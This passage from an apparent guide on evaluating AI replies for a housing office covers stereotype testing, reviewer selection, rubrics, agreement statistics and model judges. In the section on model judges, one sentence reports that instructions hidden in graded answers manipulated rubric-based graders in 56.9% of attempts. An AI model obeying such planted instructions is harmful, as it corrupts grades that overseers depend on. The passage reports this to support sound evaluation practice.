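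Community-collected lists of stereotypes help with a different part of the problem. For *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), local partners telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and asked each for 10 to 15 common stereotypes. Participants also rated how offensive and how widespread each one was. The resulting list has 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 native languages.

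Many interviewers spoke the local language fluently but couldn't write it well, so for most of the languages, interviewers wrote the answers down in English and linguists translated them back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English.

Verma and colleagues then tested whether models would link a group to a stereotype without any evidence. With Kenyan stereotypes in English, Gemini 3 Pro did so 36.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.5%. Across six models and four countries, the rate was higher in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, so testing only in English would often have understated the problem.

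Linking words in an artificial test is very different from giving a tenant bad advice, so a housing office can make better use of a list of stereotypes by turning its entries into realistic messages. The list has 128 stereotypes about witchcraft and black magic, mostly aimed at ethnic groups. For example, a tenant might ask for a transfer because people from her neighbour's ethnic group "practise witchcraft". A good reply would reject the generalisation but still ask whether the neighbour had done anything the office should deal with.

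### Who grades the answers

Graders from different backgrounds notice different problems. Pfohl and colleagues used 282 graders: 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the public. On a shared set of answers, the public reported bias more often than either group of experts. Among the public, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants reported more than White participants, but men and women didn't differ significantly. Members of the public may have noticed problems the experts missed, or they may have been more cautious about medical claims they couldn't check.

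When a Med-PaLM 2 answer included the myth that Black patients have thicker skin than White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged it. The answer would have passed a majority vote, so a flag for demographic bias from a single grader should be enough to trigger a second look.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences. They recruited 123 Americans to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that crossed three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Because everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups couldn't come from some groups seeing worse conversations. White graders agreed with one another most by two measures, but Latino graders did by a third. Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which African American and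 LGBTQ graders rated the toxicity of comments differently from other people.

Recruiting a balanced panel is harder than planning one. The team dropped 19 graders for signs of poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were from Generation Z and only 27 from Generation X or older. A small organisation should therefore recruit more people than it needs, especially from hard-to-reach groups.

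The housing office can't afford 104 graders, and two or three from each group would be too few to distinguish the group's view from one person's. It can still have people from the affected group read the cases that concern them. A lawyer can check whether a reply gives the right deadline, but a tenant who uses a wheelchair is more likely to notice that it tells her to hand in the form at an office with no lift. The office should pay these graders and ask them about tone, assumptions and whether they could follow the advice, while the lawyer remains responsible for checking legal accuracy.

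### Missing data, crude categories and small groups

Many organisations don't know their users' ethnicity, sexuality or disabilities. Counterfactual pairs don't require this information, because the people in them are invented. To find out whether some groups of real users get worse service, the office could attach a voluntary survey to a sample of cases and store the answers separately from tenants' files. It shouldn't have a model guess ethnicity from names, because that would create sensitive records that are often wrong.

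Graders deserve similar care. The DICES team obtained written consent, let people describe themselves and offered "prefer not to answer" for every question. If the office publishes its test set, it can use the documentation format described in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which has a field for annotators' demographics. If there are only a few graders, however, even a summary of their demographics could identify someone.

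Any list of demographic categories leaves out some distinctions. "Generation X or older", for example, groups 50-year-olds with 90-year-olds. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, signals race and gender through names and doesn't cover disability, age or national origin. Useful categories also vary by country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models on sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, and found less bias related to education than to the other four. In the African stereotype collection, the third most common basis for stereotypes was region in Nigeria and profession in Ghana. The office should ask tenants' groups which distinctions affect how people treat tenants before choosing its categories.

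The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Splitting the 12 groups in DICES by two sexes and by whether people have a disability would make 48. Most of these groups will have too few real users to measure, but the office can invent as many users as it likes for its pairs. Running the models is cheap, and Young and Matthews paid under $15 for all their commercial model runs. Grading is more expensive. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for 96 patient profiles and compared the themes in all of them, but had senior nurses grade the quality of only 500.

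The housing office could do something similar with 50 ambiguous cases, eight identities and three runs each, which makes 1,200 answers. At five minutes an answer, an expert would need 100 hours to grade them all. Software can check every answer for simple items, such as the deadline or an offer of instalments. Experts can then read the pairs that differ and a random sample of those that seem to match, since a model judge may miss demographic bias.

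## Choosing reviewers, writing rubrics and measuring agreement

Two housing lawyers may read the same reply about rent arrears and disagree on whether it passes. If this happens often, the system's score depends on who graded it, and the housing office can't tell whether a drop from 90% to 85% means the system got worse or the lawyer was stricter. Better reviewers and clearer criteria reduce disagreement but rarely remove it, so the office has to measure it and decide what to do with the replies the lawyers still disagree on.

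### Who is qualified to grade what

Many published evaluations rely on very few graders. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded language models' answers about health. In 20 of them, the only graders were one or two clinicians from a single specialty. Some studies had clinicians judge whether an answer was easy to understand or suited to patients, which patients could probably have judged better.

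The office should therefore match reviewers to individual criteria rather than whole answers. A reply in Somali about an eviction may need a Somali speaker, a tenant and a housing lawyer reading a translation. Reviewers should leave a criterion blank if they don't know enough to judge it, because readers of the results can't tell a guess from an informed judgement.

A reviewer's narrow specialisation may matter less than it seems. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench's doctors disagreed more or less when grading within their own specialty, but they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor received, so they could have missed a real effect. An office short of eviction lawyers could probably use any competent housing lawyer to review most replies.

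A short trial is a better test of a reviewer than a CV. Choi and colleagues used both to screen the freelancers who checked XL-SafetyBench. The housing office could ask candidates to grade ten replies, some with planted faults, and turn down anyone who overlooks a missing hearing date. The reviewers should not include anyone who built the system.

### From practice answers to final grades

Training starts with examples that everyone grades. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, a study of answers about cosmetic dentistry, two specialists first scored 20 practice answers to agree on how to interpret each criterion. They then graded 160 others independently. The study rightly excluded the practice answers from its results, since the specialists had already discussed them. The office should add the hardest practice answers to the rubric,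 with a sentence on why each passed or failed.

Reviewers shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. When Choi and colleagues had native speakers check a model judge, the spreadsheet included a column naming the model that wrote each response, and the instructions were to ignore it. Deleting the column would have been safer. Length and layout can also reveal the source. Rutunda and colleagues thought their graders favoured the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The office can remove formatting before the legal check and restore it when a tenant judges clarity.

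Two people should grade a fairly large random sample of the answers without seeing each other's marks. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies, and their kappa on the hardest criterion was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so agreement could have been anywhere from close to chance to fairly good. Double-grading 240 replies would roughly halve the width of that interval. Every severe failure also needs a second reader, but the office should leave these extra readings out of its agreement figures because they aren't a random sample.

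Reviewers also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. No doctor graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement among its doctors comes from this kind of inconsistency. The office can measure it in its own reviewers with little extra work by slipping 20 answers each has already graded back into their pile a few weeks later.

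The office should calculate agreement before reviewers discuss their grades, as in the dental study. In Rwanda, pairs of doctors scored answers independently and then met to bring their scores within one point of each other. Their final scores agree closely by design, so that agreement is weak evidence of how clear the criteria were.

Low agreement on one criterion is usually a reason to rewrite it. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The test's developers narrowed the rubric's questions and arranged them in a flow, and calibrated clinicians using the rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. After a rewrite, reviewers have to regrade earlier answers on the changed criterion. The office should measure agreement on new answers, because reviewers will remember the ones they argued about.

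Reviewers will still disagree about some outputs. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* had two experts score 360 responses from 0 to 24. They differed on 125, mostly by a point or two. A third expert settled the 18 widest gaps, of three to eight points, and the study averaged the two scores for the rest. Averaging is sensible for small gaps, but it can hide a serious risk. If one lawyer says a reply could lead to the tenant losing her home and another finds it excellent, the average makes the reply look mediocre. A third lawyer should decide, give a reason in writing and leave the original grades on record.

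### General scales and yes/no criteria

A reviewer using a general scale might rate a reply's accuracy from 1 to 5, while one using criteria written for the case answers questions such as "Does the reply give 14 March as the last day to respond?" and "Does it tell the tenant to attend the hearing?"

Five-point scales were the most common in the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, but reviewers in some studies had trouble telling neighbouring scores apart. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies didn't define their criteria at all.

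*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compares rating scales with yes/no criteria for grading answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes and obesity. A team at Google broke the scales into many yes/no criteria. Reviewers agreed with each other significantly more often when they used the criteria, but the full lists took them too long. The team then removed the criteria that were irrelevant to each answer, and grading took about half as long as it did with the scales.

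The yes/no criteria were also better at detecting missing information. The team took real data from 141 people with metabolic conditions and had a model answer their health questions with and without the key test results. An automated grader using yes/no criteria consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without those results, while its scores on the general scales varied erratically.

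The shortened lists could leave out criteria that matter in high-stakes text. Google's Gemini was given both the question and the answer, and it picked the relevant criteria correctly 77% of the time. If a reply never mentions the hearing, a filter like this might remove the criterion about attending it, and the score would not reflect the omission. The office should mark such criteria as compulsory.

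Experts can also disagree about which criteria to include. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics to test software that drafts medical notes. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the software. Two clinicians wrote rubrics for each of the 823 cases. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes without knowing which company's model had produced them, then wrote weighted criteria. A model scored both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

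This is a good check that a rubric expresses what its writer thinks, and the housing office could copy it, but it doesn't show that another expert would agree. In later rounds of testing, the two clinicians' rubrics for a case ranked the same ten notes with a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, they put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Most notes scored highly by then, which left less to rank, but precise criteria had evidently shifted some of the disagreement from grading notes to writing rubrics. This is another reason to have two experts approve the rubric for a dangerous case before anyone uses it.

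Yes/no criteria suit deadlines, amounts, required warnings and forbidden advice. Tone and clarity come in degrees, and Metwally and McDuff accept that a scale's finer distinctions are sometimes useful. A scale works better when each level has a description. On XL-SafetyBench's cultural sensitivity scale, 5 means breaking the norm would strongly offend most of the population, and 1 means the norm isn't sensitive or people no longer observe it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the VERA-MH rubric, used named levels such as "High Potential for Harm" and "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Reviewers may find it easier to agree on consequences like these than on the difference between a 2 and a 3.

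### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers that two reviewers grade the same. It is easy to understand, but two careless reviewers who pass nearly everything will score very well on it.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their overall pass rate but assigned grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

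If two reviewers score the same output differently, ordinary kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. *Weighted kappa* gives larger gaps more weight. In the common quadratic version, the weight is the square of the gap, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers, with scales or yes/no grades, and with missing grades, so it suits an office where different pairs of part-time reviewers grade different answers. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

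Medical studies also use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the reviewers. Readers need to check whether an ICC describes one reviewer or the average of several. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* reports ICCs of 0.55 to 0.65 on three qualities, including empathy, for the average of three reviewers. An ICC of 0.60 for the average of three reviewers corresponds to about 0.33 for one.

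A comparison of systems can still be useful when reviewers often disagree on single answers. In the English sample of the orthodontic study, each rater put the three models in the same order on empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation. The housing office could use grades like these to choose a vendor, but it couldn't rely on one reviewer's grade to decide whether a particular reply was safe.

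### When failures are rare

Suppose reviewers A and B grade 1,000 replies. Both pass 960, both fail 4, and they disagree on the other 36, with each failing 18 that the other passes.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 960 | 18 |
| A fails | 18 | 4 |

The two reviewers agree on 96.4% of the replies. But each passes 97.8%, so they would agree on about 95.7% by chance (0.978² + 0.022²). Kappa is (0.964 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957), or about 0.16. Both reviewers fail only 4 of the 40 replies that at least one of them fails, and B fails only 18% of the replies that A fails.

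Such a low kappa matters in a safety test because the test is meant to find failures, and these two reviewers rarely identify the same ones. Either many of their 40 failures are false alarms, or each reviewer is missing a lot. If all 40 were real faults and the reviewers had found them independently, about 80 more would remain that neither had noticed. Some researchers regard a kappa this low as a statistical artefact. For XL-SafetyBench's validity checks, Choi and colleagues reported percent agreement because both native speakers answered yes for more than 90% of items, and kappa falls towards zero on such lopsided data. That was reasonable for choosing natural-sounding prompts, where most candidates were fine.

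A drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. Suppose two reviewers make errors independently, each catching 90% of bad replies and wrongly failing 2% of good ones. If 1% of replies are bad, they agree 96% of the time and their kappa is 0.27. If half are bad, they agree only 89% of the time, but their kappa rises to 0.78. A higher kappa on a batch with more bad replies therefore doesn't show that an office's reviewers have improved.

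The office should publish all four counts, percent agreement, and kappa with its margin of error. It should also test agreement separately on a batch with many suspected failures, because four shared failures are too few to show whether reviewers recognise the same dangers.

### What levels to expect

The gap between percent agreement and kappa also appears in real data. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's verdicts on whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful matched those of human experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

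In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability but didn't publish a kappa or the split between desirable and undesirable responses. If the split was even, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% of the responses were desirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

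HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4, given that doctors marked 77% of criteria as met and nearly all cases had two graders.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 mental health responses on eight factors with a calibrated rubric, and the ICCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

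| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* | Urgency of a medical case | Kappa 0.98 |
| *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication* | Practicality, empathy and structure of dental answers | Kappa 0.78 to 0.85 |
| *VERA-MH* | Safety of chatbot replies about suicide | 0.77, corrected for chance |
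| *What Users Cannot See* | Three features of emotional support | Kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Choi and colleagues | Cultural sensitivity | Weighted kappa 0.50 |
| OpenAI | Desirability of mental health responses | 71% to 77% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rule violations in BabelSafe's borderline responses | 72.6% match with the dataset's labels |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* | Eight qualities of mental health responses | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

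These figures use different measures and different mixes of answers, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. But agreement tends to be high when reviewers apply a settled standard and low when they have to decide what good help looks like. A kappa of 0.5 would be ordinary for tone, but if an office's lawyers reach only 0.5 on court deadlines, there is a problem with the rubric or the lawyers.

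### Is disagreement noise or information?

One view is that disagreement between reviewers is error, which training, clearer criteria and adjudication should reduce. If two doctors would give the same patient different advice for no good reason, the patient's treatment depends on which doctor they happen to see. Borgohain and Mariathas use a framework from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, which distinguishes consistent strictness or leniency, differences between reviewers on particular cases, and variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next.

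HealthBench offers some support for this view, since its doctors disagreed more about conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording, but not about those with genuine medical uncertainty. Retraining strict or lenient doctors would achieve little, because consistent differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Ignoring the votes of the seven most erratic doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between doctors and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained, and nobody can say how much of that is carelessness rather than considered judgement.

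The opposing view is that experts often disagree for good reasons, and that averaging their grades hides a real choice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* bases this argument on the three psychiatrists' explanations of their ratings. Each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so they rated the same response differently. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they tolerated different levels of risk and differed on how directive a model should be.

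This seems to contradict the agreement of 0.77 that clinicians reached on suicide risk with VERA-MH. The most likely explanation is that the rubrics covered different questions, since VERA-MH's was narrowed to safety while the psychiatrists rated eight broader factors. Clinicians can agree that a reply must direct a suicidal person to human help and still disagree about how firmly it should do so. Narrowing a rubric is a legitimate way to get consistent safety grades, but some of the improvement may come from leaving out the contested questions.

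Disagreement on BabelSafe's borderline responses also seems to be more than random error. Individual native speakers matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 82.7% of the time. If every person had the same independent chance of matching on every response, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, where the label may be wrong or the rule open to more than one reading.

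The housing office can separate reviewer mistakes from real disagreements by having both reviewers write down their reasons. A reviewer who missed a sentence or misremembered a rule will usually change her grade when she sees the error. This should settle most disputes about dates, amounts and legal duties. If both reviewers keep their grades after seeing the same facts, the disagreement is worth reporting. For example, two good lawyers may differ on whether a reply should urge a tenant to negotiate with her landlord or prepare for court.

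The office can report the spread as a strict score and a lenient one. If reviewers all pass 255 of 300 replies, all fail 15 and split on 30, the system scores 85% when disputed replies count as failures and 95% when they count as passes. Two reviewers can show that a reply is disputed but not which view is more common, so about five reviewers should judge the most important disputed replies. The live system still has to give tenants one kind of advice, so a named person should choose it, write the choice into the rubric and record the objections.

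Deleting disputed cases loses this information. The Rwandan study's 18 deletions hardly affected its averages, because even if the missing answers had scored a full point lower than the rest, the overall average would have changed by only about 0.03.

Deleting disputed items does much more damage to a test for rare harms. Suppose the office grades 300 replies about urgent evictions, deletes ten on which its lawyers can't agree, and passes the other 290. It would report no failures and a failure rate that is probably at most about 1%. If five of the deleted replies were dangerous, the failure rate in the test was 1.7%. The office should count disputed replies as failures until someone resolves the disagreement.

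### Pay, distress and fatigue

Paying graders per item, as the Rwandan project did, rewards speed. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but the rate has to reflect the expertise the task requires. Zhao and colleagues paid native speakers $12 an hour to label BabelSafe's items and legal professionals $30 an hour to check its rules against the original regulations. A housing lawyer would probably not accept the lower rate.

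Some of the replies will concern violence, abuse or suicide. Choi and colleagues warned their reviewers about this beforehand and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. Such precautions protect reviewers and also the results, because a distressed reviewer may skim the replies that need the closest reading. The office should let reviewers decline a topic, spread the worst cases across several people and sessions, and offer reviewers someone to talk to.

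Tired reviewers may be especially likely to miss omissions. The office can check for fatigue by recording the time of each grade and comparing failure rates early and late in a session. It should also shuffle the replies so that no system or language always comes last.

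## Using model judges to extend expert grading

Grading 5,000 replies at five minutes each would take one expert about 417 hours. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs, can grade them for a few hundred dollars. But the housing office still needs its lawyers to grade some of the replies, because it can rely on the judge's scores only where it has checked them against expert grades.

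### Setting up and checking a judge

The office first writes the judge's instructions. It should give the judge the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, as OpenAI did for HealthBench. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automated grading in law, recommends that the judge also quote the passage behind each verdict, so that a person can check it quickly. Ordinary software should add up the points, because language models make mistakes when adding. The review also cites tests in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts. A tenant's message could contain such instructions, and a drafted reply might repeat them.

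Experts then grade a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. For example, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) drew three random items for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria decided whether each answer met them, without seeing one another's decisions or the automated grader's. To find out how well a physician would do in the grader's place, the study scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed.

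Without a comparison like this, a judge can look better than the experts when it is merely as good. Suppose two experts and a judge are each correct 88% of the time, with independent errors. The experts will agree with each other only 79% of the time, so the judge's 88% agreement with the correct verdict will look better. Hisada and colleagues compared nine judge set-ups with grades that a panel had settled after physicians disagreed. All nine matched the settled grades better than individual physicians matched each other, with a kappa of 0.70 for the best judge and 0.51 for the physicians, but that doesn't show that the judges were better than a physician.

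The study of 159 items accepted its model grader if the grader's agreement score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. A small sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. The office should instead set a minimum agreement score in advance and accept a judge only if the low end of its interval is above that minimum.

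Finally, for each criterion and each language, the office takes the replies that experts failed and counts how many the judge also failed. Overall agreement can hide missed failures, as it did for Japanese in the joint government test.

An evaluation team should also try several model judges, because the most capable model isn't always the best grader. In the comparison by Hisada and colleagues, grades from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, matched the physicians' grades as well as Claude Opus 5.5's did and better than GPT-6.1-Sol's.

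### Five judges and six doctors in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested model judges on the Rwandan project's answers to community health workers. The six graders, all general practitioners with three to five years' experience, had already scored about 3,000 answers on the project's 11 scales. Five language models scored the same answers. Each received the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers, but no Rwandan clinical guidelines.

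Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability.

| Grader | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Tendency | Effect of length | Gap from doctors in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 | 0.05 points wider |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 | 0.24 points wider |
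| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria | 1.20 | 0.12 points wider |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria | 3.38 | 0.10 points wider, but uncertain |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 | 0.13 points narrower |
| Doctors | – | – | 1.20 | – |

The length column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. Gemini and Claude clearly favoured long answers despite the instruction.

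Combining the judges helped a little. A panel weighted 45% Claude, 38% Gemini and 16% MedGemma matched the doctors on five criteria, while a plain average of all five models matched on only one. The researchers fitted the weights to the same doctors' scores they used to test the panel, so the fifth match might not hold up on new answers.

The judges all failed on demographic bias, giving virtually every answer a perfect score for avoiding it. The doctors saw some bias, although they didn't always agree where.

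Agreement on single answers was low, with a mean kappa of 0.32 between doctors, 0.22 between a model and a doctor, and 0.53 between models. Because the models agreed with one another much more than with the doctors, agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that either is right.

The gap between 0.32 and 0.22 may overstate how much worse the judges were, because the doctors had reconciled their scores first. The doctors were also biased towards answers by other clinicians, more strongly than any judge was towards answers from its own model family. But matching the doctors on a criterion is a fairly weak achievement, because it only requires similar average scores. A judge that gave every answer 4.5 would match doctors who averaged 4.5, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

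Grading an answer cost about $0.12 with Claude and $9.17 with a doctor, so $1,000 buys more than 8,000 scores from Claude or 109 from a doctor.

### Why HealthBench's grader seemed to do better

OpenAI's validation of HealthBench was much more encouraging. GPT-4.1 judged replies against the 34 shared criteria and agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas give its F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts, as 0.709. The same measure between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. Those physicians often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement wasn't a demanding standard.

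The form of the criteria may explain the better result. HealthBench's grader answered specific yes/no questions, while the Rwandan judges rated broad qualities from 1 to 5. Other studies mostly support this explanation. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that a grader with yes/no criteria for each case came closer to physicians' judgments than a model that gave a general score. In finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a structured rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627. But someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

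In one study that Nagl reviews, giving a model judge the sample solution and grading scheme for German law exams raised its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. These materials increased GPT-5's agreement with the graders but reduced GPT-5.1's, so an office has to repeat its checks even when it moves to the next version of the same judge.

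A model judge can grade badly even when it has good criteria. A Polish exam committee failed three model-written legal rulings for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same rulings 85 to 90.

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still pass a dangerous answer, if none of the criteria covers the error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single medical error in otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the benchmarks' own criteria. On HealthBench, the original scored higher than the altered version only about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and ties were the most common result. Criteria written for each question did slightly better than generic ones, at 61% against 54%. Clinicians agreed that wrong doses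 could change a patient's treatment, yet these were among the errors the criteria caught least often. Some of the good agreement on HealthBench may therefore come from asking the grader narrower questions.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. This caught more than three quarters of the planted errors in a set of pairs that had tied when scored on the criteria. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the flagged claims were real mistakes.

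Local knowledge, which the doctors had and the model judges may have lacked, could also explain the Rwandan result. It is less likely to be the main cause, though, because the judges didn't fail on "understanding of local context" the way they failed on demographic bias, and the best judge's grades were only slightly further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda than in English.

Some local knowledge also belongs in the criteria, because even a judge with that knowledge will give the wrong verdict if it follows a wrong criterion. Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies twice, once with HealthBench criteria translated into Japanese and once with criteria that physicians had adapted for Japan. Where the wording had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped. The rate for identical criteria was 7.3%, which reflects only the noise from grading twice. In a chest pain case, the translated criteria required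 Brazil's emergency numbers. All 54 replies failed that criterion, but 48 passed once it required Japan's number, 119.

The form of the criteria therefore looks like the more important cause. Williams and colleagues did not test this directly, which would require grading the Rwandan answers with yes/no criteria written for each question.

### Judges and missing facts

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges notice what a text leaves out. It used 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations, of the kind that AI software now drafts from recordings. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single planted fault, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The judges read each note with the transcript of the consultation. The lead author works for a company whose own judge was among those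 tested, and that judge did no better than the others.

The team's eight main judge designs ranked notes with added or altered content below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For notes with missing facts, the range was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. An omission leaves the judge no sentence to check against the transcript. The task is harder in live use, where there is no clean version for comparison. When the researchers told the judges to check for completeness as well as accuracy, the designs that gave yes/no verdicts flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean notes. Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not solve the problem.

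Listing the facts before judging the note recovered part of the loss. One model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then decided whether the note contained each one. On held-out pairs, this raised the figure for missing facts to 79%, compared with 53% to 65% for the best of the eight designs. The list alone accounted for about a third of the gain, and judging each fact separately accounted for the rest.

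Results on single notes were still modest. A version that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A cheaper version, which did both steps in one long call to the model, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. Both did worst when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else.

The way an office combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because an omission removes only one of about 38 facts. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes whose share of listed facts fell below a cutoff caught 7.6%. The housing office should therefore fail any reply that leaves out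 the hearing date, however many other criteria it meets.

Williams and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their judges came closer to the doctors' average scores on omitted information than on irrelevant content. But a judge can match the doctors' average without correctly identifying which answers left something out.

Flagging critical facts works only if graders agree on which facts are critical. When two models graded severity without written guidance, their agreement had a kappa of 0.18. With a shared written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the two runs also used different pairs of models and different items, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. A physician on the research team then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades. Fourteen grades matched exactly, and the other six were one level apart.

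### Correcting the judge's score

Even a biased judge can help estimate an overall pass rate. *Prediction-powered inference* measures the judge's average error on a sample that experts have also graded, then subtracts that error from the judge's average score. Each extra output the judge scores makes the estimate more precise without adding new bias, according to *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

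Suppose a judge passes 95% of 5,000 outputs. On a further random sample of 400, it passes 94% and experts pass 88%. The judge is too lenient by six points, so the corrected estimate is

95% − (94% − 88%) = 89%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which leads to a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m]

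where p is the judge's pass rate on the n outputs that only it scored, m is the number of outputs that experts also graded, d is the share of those m on which the judge and the experts disagree, and b is the difference between their pass rates. If they disagree on 8% of the 400, the margin is about 2.8 points. The 400 expert grades alone would give 88%, with a margin of 3.2 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but the 5,000 extra scores add little precision. They are worth about 125 more expert grades, or ten hours of a lawyer's time.

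More judge scores would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between the judge and the experts on the 400 outputs. If they disagreed on 12% of those outputs, with the same six-point gap, the margin would be 3.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. If they disagreed on 3%, with a one-point gap, the margin would fall to 1.9 points, as good as about 1,100 expert grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise found that a corrected score can be more precise than human grading alone if the judge is accurate enough.

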